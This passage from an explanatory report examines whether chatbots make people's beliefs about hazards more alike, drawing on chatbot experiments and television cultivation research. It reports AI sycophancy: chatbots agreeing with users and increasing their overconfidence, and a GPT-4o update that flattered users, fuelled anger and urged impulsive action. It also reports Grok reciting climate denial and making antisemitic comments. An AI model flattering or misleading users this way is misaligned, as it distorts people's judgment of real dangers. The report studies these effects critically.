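| Half ask, answers go halfway, and most of the effect fades | 16.1 | 22.5 |

With all three complications, the spread of beliefs falls by only 2 percent, which would be very hard to detect. If beliefs followed a bell curve and researchers measured them only once, after the conversations, an experiment would need nearly 20,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a fall that small. Detecting a 20 percent fall would take about 160 people in each group.

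### Opinions about policy

The largest experiment to measure the spread of opinions found no convergence. In DeliberationBench, which had 4,088 participants, average opinions on policy shifted much as they had in deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of answers to each of the 65 proposals before and after the conversations. It rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after conversations about policy, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls.

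The rise is uncertain. It was statistically significant when the researchers compared people's answers before and after, but not when they compared the change with the change in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time). Some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice.

The experiment is better evidence against a large fall in the spread of answers. If the answers to a typical proposal started with a standard deviation of 3 points, moving everyone a fifth of the way toward a shared answer would have lowered it by 0.6, and even a w of 0.05 would have lowered it by 0.15. Answers shifted in a common direction, but the average Democrat and the average Republican did not end up closer together either. The distance between them changed by only 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations,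 which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas it fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a human opponent would, though they did not test this. Sycophancy could explain why the spread didn't fall, but it explains a rise less well, unless the chatbots encouraged people to go beyond their original opinions.

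Another possibility is that the conversations gave people no single answer to converge on. One proposal was that the United States should encourage a new generation of nuclear plants. A chatbot discussing it would probably offer arguments on both sides, and people could accept whichever suited them. Someone who had chosen 5 because they had never thought about nuclear power might move to 8, and someone else might move to 2. The spread would then rise because people had formed opinions, even if the chatbot flattered no one.

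Each chatbot user also has a private conversation, whereas participants in a deliberative poll share materials and discussions, so it isn't surprising that these polls bring people's beliefs closer together.

If the lack of a shared answer is the main reason, the result may not apply to estimates of danger. People who ask how likely a reactor accident is may well get a figure, and their figures may be similar. DeliberationBench is therefore stronger evidence about what people want done about climate change or AI than about how dangerous they think these are. A closer test would measure w directly, using probabilities, and compare the change in spread with that in a group who searched the web instead. No published experiment on a hazard appears to have reported the change in spread from such a comparison.

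### A shared shift in values

A smaller experiment also found that people moved in the same direction without clearly becoming more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After each dilemma, the participants answered a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, three-quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed passage about it that the researchers had assembled from the same three models' output.

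The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, but people who had talked with one still gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference from those who had read the passage was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6. The three chatbots had similar effects. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI.

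The paper concludes that the shift occurred "without detectable convergence in value directions or advice". Compared with the other group, the overall spread of people's values had not changed measurably just after the conversations, but one dilemma later, when the common shift had faded, it was lower by about 27 percent of its starting level. People had become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but not in which values they favoured. For example, a person who cares slightly more about achievement than tradition and one who cares far more about achievement could become more alike without either changing which value they put first.

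This delayed convergence is hard to interpret. It held up under several measures of spread, but part of the difference arose because the comparison group's values became more varied. If the conversations caused the convergence, it is odd that it became clearer after they ended.

The earlier failure to find convergence is also weak evidence, because each group had only 50 people. The researchers calculated that comparing one chatbot with the fixed passage could reliably detect only a change in spread of roughly a quarter or more. The formula predicts a fall of a fifth for a w of 0.2, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of that size. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a study large enough to detect a change in the average may be too small to detect a change in spread.

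The written advice is more informative. Each chatbot's replies to different people about the same dilemma were much alike, with an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages those people wrote. The participants then reused some of their chatbot's words and ideas in the advice they wrote, but their advice was no more alike than the comparison group's.

However, the comparison group had seen even more uniform AI writing than the people who talked with chatbots, because everyone in that group with the same dilemma read the same passage. The result suggests that a conversation makes people's advice no more uniform than a single shared text does, but both could still make it more uniform than no AI at all. The chatbots also could not recommend anything, so there was again no shared answer to adopt.

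### Chatbots that give way

In an argument, the chatbot may change position more than the person does. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement against their view. Others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. In some of these debates, the researchers also gave GPT-4o personal details about the participant, including age, occupation and existing opinions.

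| | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated with the ordinary chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with the personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

These changes are on a 5-point scale and count movement in either direction. People who debated with a chatbot did not change their opinions significantly more than those who read the statement. The researchers had the chatbot rate its own agreement after the debate, and it usually ended up closer to neutral without switching sides.

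The two sides began about 3.5 points apart, so the ordinary chatbot moved roughly a third of the way toward the other side and the personalized one about two-fifths. Both shifts are a little smaller than the halfway shift assumed in the earlier example. But the researchers had assigned GPT-4o its position, and the other side kept arguing. The model might move less when its answer is a well-documented fact, or when the user asks only one question.

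Jiang, Guo and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the changes on both sides. The evidence is weak, because the average changes with the two chatbots were close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Their conclusion is still plausible, since a chatbot that knows its user's opinions can agree with them from the first message. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that chatbots often become more sycophantic when they have a record of earlier interaction. Participants rated, among other things, how closely a chatbot's political explanations matched their own views.

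Older chatbots also tended to agree with users. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on 333 opinions adapted from tweets, some of them about climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, though the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2. Those chatbots are long out of date, and the wide range suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on how a developer builds a product.

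Several studies suggest that sycophancy also affects how firmly people hold their beliefs. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, quotes a *Science* article which found that chatbots from mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, and left users more convinced that they were right. Those actions involved conflicts with other people, not hazards. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), whose title reports the one effect required, under the formula, for people's beliefs to move apart. If an alarmed person becomes more alarmed and a calm person calmer, the spread of beliefs increases.

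Greater confidence could preserve differences between people's beliefs even if nobody became more extreme. A parent who is surer that a vaccine is dangerous will probably give less weight to later sources that disagree, including other chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats higher confidence as the expected result of using an unmodified chatbot and cites the study by Rathje and colleagues in support.

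As the title of Tappin's article suggests, the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Even a fairly sycophantic chatbot could bring parents' beliefs closer together than friends who share their worries would.

### Chatbots that argue back

Researchers can also instruct a chatbot to challenge its users instead of flattering them. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked Americans their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view, while a comparison group chatted about firefighters. The two experiments, from early 2025, included 1,035 people.

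People who heard the counterarguments held less extreme opinions afterwards than the comparison group, by about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale where 5 is the most extreme position. A blunt chatbot reduced extremity about as much as one that acknowledged the other view and asked questions, but people who talked with the politer one felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them. The evidence comes mainly from combining the two experiments, since the first alone found no significant difference in extremity between the groups.

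Hruschka and Appel measured how far each person was from the middle of the scale, not how far people were from one another. If everyone in a town moved from 9 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, their opinions would be less extreme but no closer together. If half the town moved from 9 to 8 and the other half from 1 to 2, their opinions would be both less extreme and closer together. The researchers chose topics on which Americans hold opposing views, so the second case is probably nearer to what happened.

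Based on their averages, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 4.2 points to about 3.8 in each experiment. This is a rough estimate that treats the four topics as one scale and assumes equal numbers of people on each side. Not all of this fall came from the counterarguments. The figures include the comparison group, and many people would have given a milder answer the second time anyway, because the researchers had selected each person's most extreme one.

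The participants' distances from the middle also became more varied, which suggests that some people moved a long way and others hardly at all. The averaging formula leaves out this difference because it gives everyone the same w. If the people with the most extreme beliefs about a hazard are also the least willing to listen, the spread will fall by less than the formula predicts.

These experiments show that a chatbot can make opinions less extreme if it is designed to argue against them. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to do this. People might also stop using a chatbot that always disputed their strongest opinions, though participants who talked with the politer version were fairly willing to do so again.

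### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

The best-known claim that chatbots bring people's beliefs closer together comes from Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He concluded that all the popular chatbots he tested nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate, expert-aligned ones. Grok pulled conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, including the supposed link between vaccines and autism.

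This analysis used simulated users, so it did not measure changes in real people's beliefs. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss every topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no background information. In a critical article in UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that the simulated users were themselves language models, some instructed to hold opinions taken from the survey. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the starting opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's reply (20 percent).

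That is the averaging formula with a w of 0.2. Because the replies were more moderate than the hardliners' opinions, the formula had to move the hardliners toward the middle. It would have done so even if real users ignored chatbots completely. Comparing a chatbot's answers with people's survey positions can show in which direction the chatbot might shift their opinions, but not whether their opinions would change.

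Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 percent weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science*, evidently the persuasion trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. Twenty percent is a reasonable estimate of what happens just after a persuasive conversation, and it is close to the w of about 0.16 in the HPV vaccine trial. It is probably too high for ordinary use, and more so a month later.

Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch, unfairly, of ignoring sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch writes that the pull toward the centre remained even when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings. This finding is the most useful part of the analysis because it concerns what the chatbots said and does not depend on the assumed weight. It suggests that the chatbots did not simply repeat their users' opinions, so someone with extreme views would at least read something more moderate. However, simulated users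 may argue less stubbornly than real ones, and GPT-4o conceded a good deal to the real people who debated with it.

Because Grok differs from the other chatbots, people may choose chatbots along political lines. If conservatives mostly used Grok and liberals mostly used ChatGPT, each group might converge on a different answer. Burn-Murdoch writes that the moderating effect remained after he accounted for partisan differences in which chatbots people use. The averaging formula also suggests that this sorting would move the groups only slightly apart. With a w of 0.2, a 10-point difference between two chatbots' answers about a hazard would add only 2 points to the distance between their users. In DeliberationBench, which included Grok, real users' opinions changed in similar ways whichever chatbot they talked to.

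## What television and news research shows about long exposure

Most chatbot trials measure people's beliefs within minutes of a conversation, and the longest follow-up came about ten months later. Someone who consults chatbots for twenty years could change in ways that these trials can't detect. Researchers have had time to study long-term exposure to television, and much of their work has been about fear.

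The best-known research programme began in 1967 under George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania. His cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe that the real world resembles the one on the screen. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, most earlier studies looked for changes caused by individual messages or genres, whereas cultivation researchers study the effects of television as a whole.

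### Counting violence and measuring fear

*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) drew on 1,674 television programs from 1967 to 1979, in which trained observers had noted who hurt or threatened whom. In evening dramas from 1969 to 1976, 64 percent of major characters committed violence, suffered it, or both. For comparison, the researchers used official figures, which showed 0.32 violent crimes per 100 Americans.

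The team then tested whether viewers' beliefs resembled the world shown on television. In one survey question, they asked whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. They counted "1 in 10" as the television answer and compared people who watched more than four hours a day with people who watched less than two.

Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, points out that both options were wrong. The highest crime figure that Gerbner and his team cite is 3.3 victims per 100 people. If that is a yearly rate, the weekly chance is about 1 in 1,600, so even the "realistic" answer was about 16 times too high, unless people were also counting scuffles that never reach the crime figures. Researchers can still use the question to find differences between heavy and light viewers, but not to show that light viewers judged the danger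 correctly.

The researchers also asked people whether they agreed that most people would take advantage of you, that you can't be too careful with people, and that people mostly look out for themselves. Heavy viewers agreed somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.12 between viewing and mistrust. Gerbner called this outlook the "mean world syndrome". The correlation shrank when the researchers accounted for education, income and other characteristics, but did not disappear.

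The team also surveyed New Jersey schoolchildren in successive years, because a single survey can't show whether television makes people fearful or fearful people watch more television. Children who watched more in one year were more fearful and mistrustful the next, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier answers, IQ and social class. But fear and mistrust also predicted later viewing, so the influence seems to have run both ways.

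### When heavy viewers agree with one another

The finding closest to homogenization is mainstreaming, in which heavy viewers from different social groups give more similar answers than light viewers from the same groups. On the question about weekly violence, 84 percent of light viewers with low incomes gave the television answer, compared with 62 percent of light viewers with high incomes. Among heavy viewers, the low-income figure was also 84 percent, and the high-income figure was almost the same.

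The table shows the same pattern for two other attitudes that Gerbner and colleagues measured. A positive correlation means that heavier viewers in the group held the attitude more strongly.

| Attitude | Group | Group's usual level | Correlation with viewing | Heavy viewers, compared with light viewers in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Did not finish high school | Highest | −0.03 | About the same |
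| Alienation | Finished high school | Middle | 0.01 | About the same |
| Alienation | Some college | Lowest | 0.14 | More alienated |
| Mistrust | Non-white | Higher | −0.10 | Less mistrustful |
| Mistrust | White | Lower | Positive | More mistrustful |

In each case, the gap between groups is smaller among heavy viewers. On alienation, the college group moves toward the others, and on mistrust, the two groups move toward each other.

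The correlations for alienation control for age, income, sex, race and several other characteristics, but not for health or employment. A college graduate who watches television for more than four hours a day may be ill or out of work, and could feel alienated for that reason.

Better evidence comes from the boys in the New Jersey study, because the researchers followed the same individuals. Among boys who watched a lot of television, those who began with little fear of violence became more fearful, while those who began with more fear became less fearful. The averaging formula predicts this pattern when people start on both sides of a shared answer and move partway toward it. But the analysis seems to rest on only about 70 boys. If the heavy viewers filled in their questionnaires less carefully, their extreme answers would have drifted toward the middle anyway.

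Gerbner's team also described an opposite process, resonance, in which television affects people most when its message fits their own lives. Even among light viewers, people in large cities were more afraid to walk near home at night than people elsewhere. The link between viewing and fear was also strongest in the cities, so the gap between city dwellers and everyone else was wider among heavy viewers. Responses also diverged by age when people were asked whether old people are the most likely victims of violent crime. Heavy viewers over 55 were 13 percentage points more likely than light viewers of that age to say they are, while heavy viewers under 30 were 3 points less likely than light viewers of their age.

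A theory that includes both mainstreaming and resonance can explain almost any result after the fact. It would be much more convincing if researchers predicted which hazards would bring groups' views together and which would drive them apart. Research on chatbots would have the same problem if it attributed every convergence to similar answers and every divergence to sycophancy.

At least one later result resembles mainstreaming. Chan and Liang (2023) describe a 2017 study in which heavy television viewers were more likely to endorse authoritarian values, and people with those values were more likely to support Donald Trump. This indirect link between viewing and support for Trump was stronger among liberals, who presumably held the least authoritarian values to begin with.

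Mainstreaming is narrower than homogenization as defined here because it concerns only the gap between groups' averages, while most disagreement about a hazard may be between people in the same group. A question with two options also measures spread crudely, since two people who both choose "1 in 10" may have very different chances in mind. Daniel Romer, of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, considers mainstreaming one of cultivation theory's most important features and writes in the center's *Cumulative Exposure* that cultivation researchers have yet to appreciate it fully.

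### How strong the effect is

Critics soon challenged the basic finding. Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same survey data in 1980 and found that people who watched no television were the most fearful and alienated, the reverse of what the theory predicts. His result counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because Americans who watched no television were by then a small and unusual group and may have had other reasons to be afraid. Other critics objected that the correlations were tiny. As Potter recounts, Gerbner's team replied that the effect was weak but persistent.

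Michael Hughes, another critic, found that the link between viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when he controlled for several characteristics at the same time. Gerbner's team answered that an overall correlation of zero can hide real correlations within groups, such as the 0.14 among people who had attended college. That is true, but anyone who divides a survey into enough groups will find some correlations by chance.

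Researchers also used different cutoffs to divide viewers into "light" and "heavy", and Potter found in an earlier study that moving the cutoffs could produce almost any pattern from the same data. Nearly all of the researchers relied on people's own reports of how much they watched.

A meta-analysis of research since the 1970s combined 3,842 results from 406 samples. The average effect was 0.107 and barely changed over the decades. If that is read as a correlation, differences in television viewing account for about 1 percent of the differences in people's beliefs (0.107² = 0.011). Smaller samples produced larger effects, which may mean that some small studies with weak results were never published. The average is a poor measure of mainstreaming because groups whose beliefs move in opposite directions partly cancel each other out.

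Comparing heavy with light viewers may also understate television's influence. Gerbner's team argued that television reached nearly everyone in the United States to some degree, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People who rarely watched still heard about programs from friends and colleagues. Chatbot research could soon face the same problem, since people who never open a chatbot already read AI summaries in search results.

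One way around this is to compare years instead of people. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* did so for 1972 to 2010. When popular dramas became more violent, fear of crime rose, even after the researchers accounted for the national crime rate. People's beliefs about how much crime there was locally did not follow the violence on television. The study has fewer than forty yearly changes, and much else changed over the period. But it suggests long exposure can increase worry, which chatbot trials have hardly measured, without increasing the perceived likelihood of harm.

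### Which hazards people think about

Cultivation researchers study what people believe about a danger, while agenda-setting researchers study which problems people consider important. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the issues the voters named and the issues the news had emphasized.

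This much larger figure isn't directly comparable to cultivation's 0.107, because McCombs and Shaw compared the news emphasis on a handful of issues with the combined answers of the whole group, which averaged out individual disagreement. Their correlation also can't show whether the coverage or the concern came first, because editors may cover the issues that already worry their readers.

An experiment by Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder, published in 1982, provides better evidence that the news affects viewers. The researchers showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, evening newscasts over several days, some with extra stories edited in. People who saw extra reports on pollution came to rate it a more important national problem, compared with people who did not see them.

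Agenda-setting can focus people's attention on the same risk without making them agree about how serious it is, and their disagreement may even grow. After a week of reports on a reactor leak, a whole town may be thinking about nuclear power, but half the residents may be more convinced than before that reactors are dangerous, while the other half are convinced that journalists are exaggerating.

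### How a warning grows or fades

The social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how warnings change as they pass between groups. An event such as an accident signals danger. Journalists, officials, experts and friends interpret the signal and pass on their own versions. The public responds to these versions, and its response can have effects far from the original event, as when customers avoid a whole industry after one company's accident.

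Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, explain that the framework calls these intermediaries "amplification stations", although they can also weaken a signal. A newspaper strengthens a signal by repeating it or dwelling on the worst outcome, and weakens it by leaving it out or burying it among reassuring or unrelated details. Kim and Jung cite a study of how German news coverage heightened the perceived risk of earthquakes in Italy by emphasizing uncertainty and dramatic outcomes.

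Kim and Jung applied the framework to generative AI in South Korea. They collected 56,468 news articles from January 2023 to June 2024 and 68,393 popular reader comments on them. A computer program sorted the text into topics. The largest news topics were about business, including companies' adoption of AI, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market. The comments were mostly negative, with topics such as fake news, game regulation and cryptocurrency losses.

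On this evidence, journalists presented AI largely as an investment, while readers' comments were much more suspicious of it. Kim and Jung conclude that the news amplified the risks of AI, but that its influence stayed largely within particular stations.

The contrast is less firm than it looks. The six largest news topics cover only about 12 percent of the sentences the program analysed, so the rest of the coverage could have included many warnings. Comments about cryptocurrency may have had little to do with AI. The researchers also kept only the comments with the best balance of likes over dislikes for each article, which are a poor sample of Korean public opinion.

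A chatbot can act like another television station, and its effect depends on what the person has already heard. Suppose two people ask a chatbot about human extinction from AI, and both read that the chance is about 10 percent, the typical estimate in Kauk's study. The answer makes the risk seem smaller to the one who has just read an article in which a scientist put it at 70 percent, and larger to the one who has never taken the idea seriously. A newspaper that printed the same figure would have the same two effects, but chatbot users choose when to ask.

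### How chatbots differ from television

Television showed danger to people who had not asked about it. Gerbner's team believed that most viewers watched whatever was on, so someone who sat down for a comedy might see a murder an hour later. A chatbot user has to raise the subject, so most answers about a hazard will go to people who are already curious or worried about it. Chatbots will therefore have less influence than the news over which hazards the public thinks about. People may often ask a chatbot about a hazard because they saw it in the news.

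Chatbots can still influence which parts of a hazard people notice. The models in Kauk's study usually blamed loss of control, so someone who asked about the danger of AI in general, but not its causes, could come away thinking mainly about machines escaping human control.

Chatbot users also get less repetition than television viewers, and cultivation depends on repetition. A person who watches four hours of television a day sees more than 1,400 hours a year, and Gerbner's team found much the same pattern of violence season after season. Few people ask a chatbot about nuclear reactors more than once or twice, so each person sees such answers rarely, even if different people read very similar ones.

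Chatbots handle danger in a similar way across subjects. A regular user might read hundreds of answers, on topics as different as mushrooms and mortgages, that give a probability, mention what experts think and recommend caution. If using chatbots for many years cultivates anything, it may be this way of thinking about risk rather than a belief about any one hazard. People might then judge new dangers by similar criteria even before asking a chatbot about them. This is a conjecture, but it is closer to Gerbner's theory than the idea that one answer about reactors changes a person permanently.

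In the 1970s, when three television networks drew over 90 percent of American viewers on a typical evening, people could also assume that their colleagues had seen the same program. Chatbot conversations are private, so two friends who have each asked about a vaccine may not realize that they read nearly the same answer, and each may take the other's agreement as independent support. Viewers who knew they had all watched the same documentary would be less likely to make that mistake, and could argue about whether it was right.

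On the other hand, a chatbot's private answer carries less social pressure. People sometimes adopt a view because they know everyone around them has heard it and seems to accept it. A chatbot user who doubts an answer can ignore it without anyone noticing.

The last difference is that a broadcast can't adapt to the person watching. A liberal and a conservative who watched the same drama in 1975 saw the same murders, even if they interpreted the story differently. A chatbot may give a milder answer to one user than to another, which slows convergence. It can also reply to a specific doubt, so one conversation may persuade someone more than one episode would. Television's small average effect therefore can't serve as an upper or lower limit for the effect of chatbots.

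Television dramas and chatbots may also affect different parts of risk perception. A crime drama frightens viewers without telling them how common murder is, which fits the finding that television violence predicted fear but not beliefs about crime rates. A chatbot usually gives facts and figures in a calm tone, so it could plausibly affect estimates of likelihood more than fear.

### Tests and proposals

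Some scholars have begun to extend cultivation theory to AI. *Cultivation Theory in the Digital Age* (2025) argues that the algorithms that select what people see online have replaced television as society's main storyteller. It suggests that mainstreaming has given way to "niche-streaming", in which people within an online community grow more alike while the communities move apart. It also calls for research on how AI-generated material shapes people's view of reality. The article does not test these proposals on chatbot users.

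Niche-streaming describes social media better than chatbots, because social media feeds can give two communities entirely different material, while rival chatbots often give both similar answers. *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape* (Boukes, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI-generated content as one of the developments that cast doubt on the old idea of a large uniform audience. Chatbots might instead partly restore such an audience if millions of people who no longer watch the same programs put their questions to the same few models.

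KFF's survey finding about false vaccine claims resembles a cultivation result because it compares frequent with infrequent users of social media and chatbots. Like Gerbner's early surveys, it cannot establish cause and effect.

A proper test would follow the same people for several years and regularly ask them about a fixed list of hazards. With their permission, researchers would record their chatbot use and the answers they received, rather than relying on participants' memory as television researchers did. About 680 people would give a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as television's, but detecting a small change in the spread of beliefs could take tens of thousands. The study would have to start before chatbot use became so common that no light users remained.

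## How model updates and feedback could move many people at once

A company can change its chatbot's answers for every user within a day or two, often without users noticing, whereas a television network that wanted to show less violence had to make new programs and wait for people to watch them. If the chatbot's new answers persuade people, beliefs in many countries could change at about the same time. A similar effect could happen more slowly if people repeat a model's answers in their own writing and developers train later models on that writing.

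### An update that lasted a weekend

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

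OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before the release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so did not announce it in advance.

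This episode is good evidence that answers can change everywhere at once, but nobody measured whether people's beliefs changed too. Since sycophancy can push people with opposing views in opposite directions, the average belief might have stayed the same even if individual beliefs changed.

Even a lasting update changes beliefs more slowly than it changes answers, because people read the new answer only when they ask. Suppose users ask about reactor safety once a year on average, at random times. About 2 percent of them will have read the new answer after a week, 8 percent after a month and 39 percent after six months. Beliefs can change together within days only if something else, such as an accident, makes many people ask in the same week.

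### Grok's answers about climate change

A later change did concern a hazard. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that in 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok 3, a new model from Musk's company xAI, whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Its answer set findings from American government scientists against claims by people who play down the danger. When a reporter asked the same question, Grok answered that the threat's immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". ChatGPT and Gemini answered yes. Dessler, who had tested chatbots for years, said that earlier versions of Grok had not promoted fringe views in this way.

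The cause is uncertain. Dessler speculated that xAI had programmed Grok to present both sides, according to NCSE's *What We're Up Against*, and xAI did not respond to the reporter's request for comment. Grok answered that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, but a chatbot is not a reliable source on why its developer changed it. Scientific American notes that Grok draws on posts from the social network X, where climate denial is common, so the new answers may not result from any decision about climate change.

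A company can change how a chatbot answers without retraining it. PolitiFact reported that xAI rewrote Grok's instructions over a holiday weekend in July 2025, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then made antisemitic comments. Those comments weren't about hazards, but an instruction to distrust the media could affect answers about almost any danger in the news.

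Grok's climate answers changed while its rivals' did not. Grok users' beliefs may therefore have shifted together, but the public as a whole could now read a wider range of answers. An update at one company could move its users' beliefs in the same direction and away from everyone else's.

The same update may also affect some users more than others. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that chatbots' answers varied widely with the information they had about the user. Grok, for example, produced climate denial for a user who appeared to be anti-science.

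Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, tested how a chatbot's instructions affect opinions in simulated groups, with language models playing the people. The groups discussed 50 controversial statements for seven rounds, with or without a chatbot. In groups of people with varied backgrounds, a chatbot instructed to be neutral changed the average final rating by 0.07 points on a 5-point scale. A chatbot that had a profile of each user and disagreed with them changed it by 0.21 points. The neutral chatbot had a larger effect, 0.12 points, in groups of similar people, perhaps because their opinions otherwise reinforced one another.

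These effects are small, and part of each may be chance, because the researchers counted differences in either direction. Simulated people may also respond more predictably than real ones. Still, a single change of instructions could plausibly move a close-knit community further than a mixed one.

### Sources that change and hazards that are new

If rival chatbots rely on the same web page, a change to that page could change all their answers on the same day. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The old page correctly reported that studies had found no link. According to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, the new page states that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines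 cause autism". The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports that the change also led researchers to distrust the agency.

Any chatbot that searched the web and treated the CDC as a reliable source could have repeated the new claim within hours, without its developer changing anything. But the models' training data included many older texts that contradicted the page, and a search would also have found that week's criticism of it. No published test seems to have compared chatbots' answers before and after the change.

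A model's training text contains little or nothing about a new hazard that could contradict the latest web pages. Suppose a new virus appears, and the first report describes ten hospital patients, three of whom have died. Another 90 people have had mild infections that no doctor recorded. The virus seems to kill 30 percent of the people it infects, but the true figure is 3 percent. News sites repeat the 30 percent figure, and every chatbot that searches the web finds it. Because the virus is in the news, millions of people ask chatbots about it that week.

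A month later, doctors have found the mild cases and chatbots give the lower figure, but only people who ask again see it. People's estimates of the risk could therefore rise together but fall at different times, or never fall for those who have lost interest.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots wouldn't all read the same early reports. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, which found that they depended on "distinct information ecosystems". This makes a shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two websites may be repeating one hospital's statement. Researchers would have to trace the chatbots' sources back to the original reports to check for this.

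Corrections may also fail to change chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections. The subjects included wars and AI-generated images, so the result may not apply to an outbreak, because health agencies would publish a great deal about it.

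People would still have seen the 30 percent figure without chatbots, in newspapers or through an ordinary search. Chatbots would make people's reactions more synchronized only if they reached people who would otherwise have missed the report, or repeated the figure without its caveats.

### How answers could feed back into later models

Feedback through training data would work in four steps:

1. A model gives many people a similar account of a hazard.
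2. Some of them repeat it in articles, posts and essays, or give the answer a thumbs-up.
3. A developer trains a new model on that writing or those ratings.
4. The new model gives the same account more often or more confidently, and people take this as fresh confirmation.

The GPT-4o update included a form of the third step, because users' ratings helped shape the model. The loop takes at least as long as training and releasing a new model, but the accumulated change then reaches all of that model's users at once.

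Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop could lock a population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new noisy but unbiased observation. The AI combines people's beliefs with its own evidence, and each person then takes the AI's estimate into account. People don't talk to one another. They treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

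Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs never settle on the right answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

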